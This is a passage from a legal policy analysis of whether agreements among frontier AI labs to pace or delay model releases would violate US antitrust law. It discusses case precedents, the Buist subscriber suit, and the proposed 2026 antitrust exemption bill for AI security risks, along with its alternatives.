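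Felstead finds little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, even under public pressure. A formal agreement to stop carries the most legal risk and could be per se illegal. Each lab could also sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and consequences for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

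The plaintiffs will probably cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors without a full inquiry. The Court made an exception for the limit in that case, a cap on televised college football games. It applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, but it still struck the cap down. Frontier labs would find it hard to claim the same exception, because each can build a model without the others' cooperation.

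The defendants' better argument is that the restraint is unfamiliar. The Supreme Court has told judges to apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreement they know well, and judges have seen few agreements about how fast a technology should improve. A shared rule that no lab releases a model until an outside evaluator has checked its safeguards also resembles an industry safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. An agreement that only limits how much models improve each year would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary cartel.

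### Safety as a defence

Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason would not help the labs much if their justification were that unrestrained competition is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare bids. The society argued that bidding would lead engineers to offer unrealistically low prices and then do poor work, endangering the public.

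The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad for a particular industry, because Congress had already settled the question. In his view, an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

Amodei's argument for pacing is very similar to the engineers'. He warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", which they also feared. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had not bought the product. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. AI differs in the possible scale of the harm, and a trial judge has no obvious way to take that into account under *Professional Engineers*.

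The labs could instead argue that their agreement improves competition. Stevens accepted that professional rules can do this, and courts have upheld joint rules that make a product better or more trustworthy. Suppose a hospital is willing to pay for an AI agent but buys none because it cannot tell which ones were carefully tested. If the labs adopt a common test and an outside body certifies the models that pass, the hospital can buy with some confidence. Sales would then rise, and labs would have a reason to compete on safety.

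This defence works well for testing and certification, but less well for delay. The hospital gets what it needs if the certifier publishes its results. It does not need the labs to promise to withhold uncertified models from everyone else. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff can defeat a justification by pointing to a less restrictive way of getting the same benefit.

The labs might reply that one disaster would destroy trust in every company's models, including the certified ones. They would need evidence that customers would react this way. They would also have to avoid arguing that customers choose badly when free to buy the riskier product, because that would repeat the engineers' argument.

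### The carmakers and pollution control

The closest precedent is a suit the Justice Department brought in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The government alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to avoid competing on pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their cooperation, which included sharing patents, as a joint effort against smog. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates acceptable to all of them. For example, they tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year, although they could have fitted them a year earlier.

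The carmakers denied this and settled within the year, without a trial or an admission. The settlement prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information about the equipment. The government had treated the pace of technical progress as something rivals must compete on, even where they had a public-spirited reason to cooperate. The European Commission took the same position in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

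The *Buist* plaintiffs can cite the 1969 case to show that their theory is not new, but not that it is correct, because no judge decided whether the carmakers had broken the law or which test applied. The government also alleged delays to specific devices, while the subscribers have so far identified no specific delays.

The cases also differ morally, because the carmakers allegedly held back equipment that protected the public, while the labs are accused of holding back capabilities so that safety measures can catch up. A jury might care a great deal about this difference, but it should matter less under *Professional Engineers*, because the legal question in both cases is whether rivals agreed to stop competing.

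The right to sue is easier to establish in *Buist* than in the smog litigation against the carmakers. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the car's owner. When farmers sued the carmakers over smog damage to their crops, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 1973 that they could not claim damages, because their losses were too far removed from the market in which the carmakers competed. The AI subscribers, by contrast, bought the product directly from the companies they are suing.

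### What the subscribers have lost

Private plaintiffs must have been injured themselves. The subscribers say that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement is overpaying. They do not claim that prices rose. Levine reports that they call the alleged injury a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

The theory is sound in principle. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and competition would have produced an upgrade in January worth another $5 a month to them. If a pact delays the upgrade until April, the subscriber loses $15, which the court would triple to $45. With ten million such subscribers, the companies would owe $450 million.

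Each number in that calculation would be hard to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show when the upgrade would have arrived without the pact, and a lab might have delayed it anyway out of caution. They would also have to show that the lab would not have charged more for the better model. The value of an upgrade also varies, since a programmer may gain a lot from a stronger model that someone who asks for recipes may not notice. This variation makes it harder to certify one class for all subscribers.

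Timing is a more immediate problem for the plaintiffs. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, and Levine reports that they concede it had not yet affected any product. This badly weakens their claim for damages. Their case for an injunction is stronger because it requires only a threatened loss. But if the labs keep releasing better models at the old pace, it will become difficult to argue that subscribers face any threat.

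In a related suit, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim. The comparison is loose because that suit concerned a supplier's terms, not an agreement between competitors.

### Asking the government for permission

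Companies may lobby together for laws that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it ruled for railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers and said the railroads' motives did not matter. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Even if they are right, the request is almost certainly protected. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

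The plaintiffs use the request as evidence instead. As Stan explains, they argue that Amodei's call for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. The law allows this to some extent. In a 1965 case about coal, the Supreme Court said a trial judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct and is not unduly prejudicial.

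It is not very strong evidence, though, because a chief executive who asks the government to permit something may be planning to do it only if the government agrees. Altman's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but it may show only that OpenAI considered its talks lawful, which is the explanation Lehane gave a day later. Also, if judges treated every request for legal clarity as a sign of guilt, companies would stop asking.

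The protection covers asking Congress for a slowdown, but it would not excuse an agreement among the labs to slow down while they waited for Congress to act. Agreeing through a private standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed would not help either. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a private association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many governments routinely turned that code into law, but the Court still refused to treat the producers' conduct as protected lobbying.

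Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, carried less antitrust risk. It proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it to is not conspiring with anyone. Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures "voluntary and unilateral", which would also keep them outside section 1.

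The November essay also describes the September plan differently. The plan's second step was originally for frontier companies to coordinate on limits to AI progress, but in November Amodei summarised it as democratic governments and industry working together, a version that depends on Congress. The change may reflect legal advice, or only a view that voluntary coordination had gone as far as it could.

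## The proposed antitrust exemption for AI security risks and its alternatives

Under *Professional Engineers*, judges may not excuse a restraint on competition because competing is dangerous, but Congress can. On 23 July 2026, about seven weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a bill to create an antitrust exemption for some AI risks (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced it in the House (H.R. 9914). An antitrust exemption is a statute that takes defined conduct outside the antitrust laws or gives firms a defence when sued.

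### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

- theft, distillation, development or deployment of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it;
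- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- autonomous improvement of AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
- weaknesses that allow unauthorised access to AI, if this creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The sponsors' main example, distillation by Chinese companies, does not fit the list neatly. A lab that catches a private Chinese company copying its model would have to show that the Chinese government owns, controls or directs the company, or else tie the copying to another listed harm, such as the spread of cyber weapons.

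The bill protects two kinds of conduct. Its sharing provision lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend another its engineers. Its delay provision lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay.

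Under both provisions, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, which means that at most an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. Courts would have to decide whether this requirement concerns what the companies did or why they did it. If it concerns only conduct, labs can meet it by not discussing launch dates or customers. If it includes motives, joint measures against distillation might not qualify, because they always also protect the labs' revenue.

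The company has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and with the required exclusive purpose. Because this is a defence, a lab might have to hand over its files and wait months or years before a court accepts it. A company that receives information must also use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

The sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), claims that the bill "explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts". The bill's text says that the sharing provision does not permit these things, or exchanges of price or cost information, but it attaches no such list to the delay provision. This could matter if labs agreed to close the same accounts to prevent distillation. Such an agreement looks like a boycott, which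 the sharing provision excludes, but labs could describe it as a limit on the use of AI, which the delay provision covers. A court would probably reject the same argument for a price-fixing agreement, though only because of the exclusive-purpose test.

The list of exclusions is also shorter than the one in the 2015 cybersecurity law that served as the bill's model. The bill drops that law's exclusions for exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive planning. Dropping the first makes sense because labs need to compare suspicious accounts to catch distillers. It is harder to see why labs should have more freedom to discuss future plans.

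The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not protect labs from an injunction if they failed to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Private plaintiffs could not make the argument about increased risk. The Justice Department could use a notice of delay only to seek an injunction. It would also have to withhold the notice from public-records requests, so customers might never learn of the agreement.

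### Earlier drafts and the bill's progress

Latta first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill with a proposal dated 18 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, but did not clearly protect the agreement to delay. Labs would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and would have lost the exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

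An even earlier draft came from the Law Reform Institute, the group through which the Just Security proposal was developed. Its main provision, which Felstead quotes from a May 2025 version, covered only information and assistance. That draft would have let the Justice Department and the FTC seek an injunction against any anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise have protected. The July bill therefore protects more than the earlier drafts did and leaves enforcers with less power to intervene.

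It is unclear whether the House voted on Latta's amendment. He introduced the separate bill five weeks later, which suggests he was not counting on the amendment. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Gold uses the past tense, so negotiators may have since removed the exemption. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

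The separate bill does not appear to have reached a vote. The American Institute of Physics's science-policy news page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the introduction of the Senate version. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Three labs and a 90-day rule

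A 2026 executive order called for labs to voluntarily let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. According to Just Security, earlier reports had suggested a 90-day window. Suppose three labs think 30 days is too short to test a model's hacking skills. Any one lab could lawfully offer 90 days alone, but it might then launch 60 days after its rivals. So the three agree that none will release a new model until the government has had it for 90 days.

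Under current law, that agreement would be an output restraint because it can delay each model's release by 60 days, and the labs' safety reasons would probably not excuse it.

Under the bill, the labs would write to the Antitrust Division, naming offensive cyber weapons as the risk and the 90-day rule as the restriction, and could start the same day. A notice that gave only a general wish to be careful would not be specific enough. It is unclear whether one notice could cover all their future models, whose abilities nobody knows yet.

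Now suppose a subscriber sues. The third lab's new model is two months behind schedule, and one of its executives has written that the rule will stop the others from launching first. That message would be strong evidence that the third lab had a commercial purpose. The other two might keep their defence, since each company has to prove its own good faith and purpose. But a court might decide that an agreement has only one purpose, and that all three labs therefore lose the defence.

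The Attorney General could argue that the rule increases risk. For example, a fourth lab with weaker safeguards might win customers during the extra 60 days, or hospitals might wait longer for a model that finds flaws in their software. But if the labs proved their defence, the Attorney General could not stop the rule merely because a 45-day delay would have been enough. An unnecessarily long delay would only be evidence that the labs had another purpose.

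A statute requiring 90 days of access would avoid these problems and also bind the fourth lab.

### Protections that already exist

Labs already have several partial protections. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This argument holds for information sharing and research, but much less for agreed delays.

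| Route | Whom it protects | Against whom | How fast | Agreed delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 agency statement on cyber threats | Companies sharing technical threat information | The Justice Department and the FTC, as a matter of policy | At once | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Private entities sharing threat indicators, defensive measures and related help | Government and private plaintiffs | At once, while the Act is in force | No |
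| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Companies in a joint research venture | All plaintiffs, but it only limits their claims | At once for the rule of reason; after a filing for lower damages | No |
| Business review letter | The companies that asked for it | The Justice Department, and only as its present intention | Often months | Only if the department agrees |
| Proposed 2026 Act | Companies dealing with a covered risk | Government and private plaintiffs, if the company proves its defence | At once for sharing; after notice for delays | Yes |

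The 2014 statement is still in force. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, points out that the agencies expressly preserved it when they withdrew their collaboration guidelines. The statement deals with information such as threat signatures and internet addresses, and the institute doubts that it adequately covers jailbreaks or poisoned training data.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which clearly covers an attack on a lab's servers. A prompt that gets weapons instructions out of a model through an ordinary chat is a harder case, because nobody has broken into anything. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers relevant research shared between labs, but would still prefer an explicit AI provision.

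Congress enacted the 2015 law for ten years, let it lapse on 1 October 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether Congress has renewed it since, so a lab's lawyer would need to check before relying on it.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began in 1984 as a law on joint research, courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. A winning defendant may also recover its legal fees.

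Felstead thinks many joint safety projects would qualify, such as designing tests for dangerous behaviour. But the statute protects people who make or carry out a contract, so it does little for two researchers who need to share information the same day. It also excludes agreements that restrict output. It protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them, which limits its value for an industry body like the one Hassabis proposed.

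Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department can say that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even after a favourable letter, it can change its mind. Felstead sees no legal barrier to a request from the labs and suggests they may fear that the department would decline to answer, leaving them more exposed than before. A letter would still suit a standing arrangement, such as a programme for testing unreleased models, where the labs can wait for a reply.

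### Felstead's proposals and models from abroad

In 2025 Felstead proposed four reforms. Congress could amend the research-venture statute or pass an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or encourage labs to request business reviews.

Felstead's amendment to the research-venture statute would let labs pause development together, but with tighter limits than the July bill has. The labs would have to show that the pause reduced a specific risk and use a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Under the bill, notices are secret, a delay has no end date, and a court reviews it only if somebody sues. The amendment would address the fear of a hidden cartel much better, although public notice of a dangerous capability might help attackers.

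Felstead names three other models for future study. The European Commission issues block exemptions, which allow whole categories of agreement that meet published conditions. Most limits on output disqualify an agreement from its exemption for joint research, so the exemption would help labs run tests together but not pause together.

Australia's model is more promising for a slowdown. Its competition regulator can exempt a class of conduct if the public benefit outweighs the harm to competition. It could count a lower risk of disaster as a benefit, which an American judge probably cannot do.

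The remaining model is section 708 of the American Defense Production Act, which lets the President arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The July bill requires no such finding, so labs could act faster but with less supervision.

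### Guidance or an exemption

The bill's supporters include Google, software trade groups, the Heritage Foundation and several AI safety organisations. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division in 2025 and is now at the think tank American Compass, said in the announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office that the exemption was well crafted to limit the risk to competition. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that if companies can coordinate on threats without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying ...". This is a good argument even if the labs have exaggerated their fear of antitrust law.

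In the announcement, the sponsors and the people they quote discuss espionage, shared warnings and joint defences, but none of them mentions agreements to delay AI. Their endorsements are therefore weak evidence of support for the delay provision, which makes the larger change to the law.

Supporters want a statute because agency guidance cannot bind private plaintiffs or states. Just Security notes that companies still felt uncertain after the 2014 statement, and that Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption 20 months later, in 2015. The article says the exemption made the law clearer, though it may not have changed much of what antitrust law permitted. The July bill would probably provide less clarity than the 2015 law, which requires a cybersecurity purpose but does not require it to be the only purpose, and does not expressly make companies prove it.

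Some antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel preferred guidance to an exemption. One feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and thought agencies could more easily amend or withdraw guidance. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and suggested issuing business review letters promptly. At least one panellist would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without either.

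Several responses to the agencies' 2026 inquiry also asked for guidance on AI. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) proposed safe harbours for joint research, safety testing and common standards. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, worries that firms unsure of the law will abandon useful projects. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbour broad enough to include collaboration on hallucinations, which the July bill would not normally cover. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has supported both guidance and legislation, asking the agencies for guidance and later endorsing the bill.

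Guidance could settle many questions about sharing, but it would do little to enable a slowdown. Abbott's safe harbours would exclude bare agreements on output. One of the Chamber's panellists also objected to agencies weighing safety against lost competition, and *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such weighing.

The Trump administration has been more supportive of AI companies defending themselves together than of their slowing down together. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But on 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), and thought the regulations would keep newcomers out and protect the leading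 companies. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar charge from the administration, after AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. "Moat" is business slang for an advantage that keeps rivals out.

The bill only partly answers this objection. Any developer could use the exemption, including a start-up that cannot afford a long legal review, and the bill contains none of the regulations that worried Ferguson. But the largest labs would not have to include smaller ones in their arrangements. The bill's statement that it does not permit monopolisation applies only to sharing, so a start-up harmed by a delay the labs had agreed on would have to challenge their purpose in agreeing to it.

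The exclusive-purpose test is the main safeguard against the ruse that Hanley and Rao suspect. It would work well against a lab whose emails discussed profits, but less well against executives who sincerely believed that a slowdown was safe and also knew it was profitable. Requiring the labs to prove their purpose helps, because a plaintiff would not have to prove what the executives intended. But that requirement also makes the exemption less reassuring to an honest lab, whose lawyer cannot know in advance what a jury will believe.

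The bill relies on internal controls to prevent security information from shaping product plans. These controls can keep a warning about a jailbreak within a security team. They are less useful when labs agree to delay a launch, because the executives who decide when to launch have to know about the agreement.

Critics also worry that a slowdown would help China or leave the public with weaker defences. The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction addresses this worry directly, but the Justice Department would have to notice the problem and prove it in court. It would also need staff who can judge the risks of frontier models, which antitrust lawyers do not normally do.

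The bill has no expiry date, so it does not address the panellist's fear that rules would become obsolete. The cybersecurity law's expiry date forced Congress to reconsider its exemption after ten years. AI changes so quickly that a shorter limit would be sensible, at least for the delay provision.

Congress may also act on distillation without settling the argument over delays. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October on a separate proposal to have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on such attacks and to bring companies together on cyber defence.
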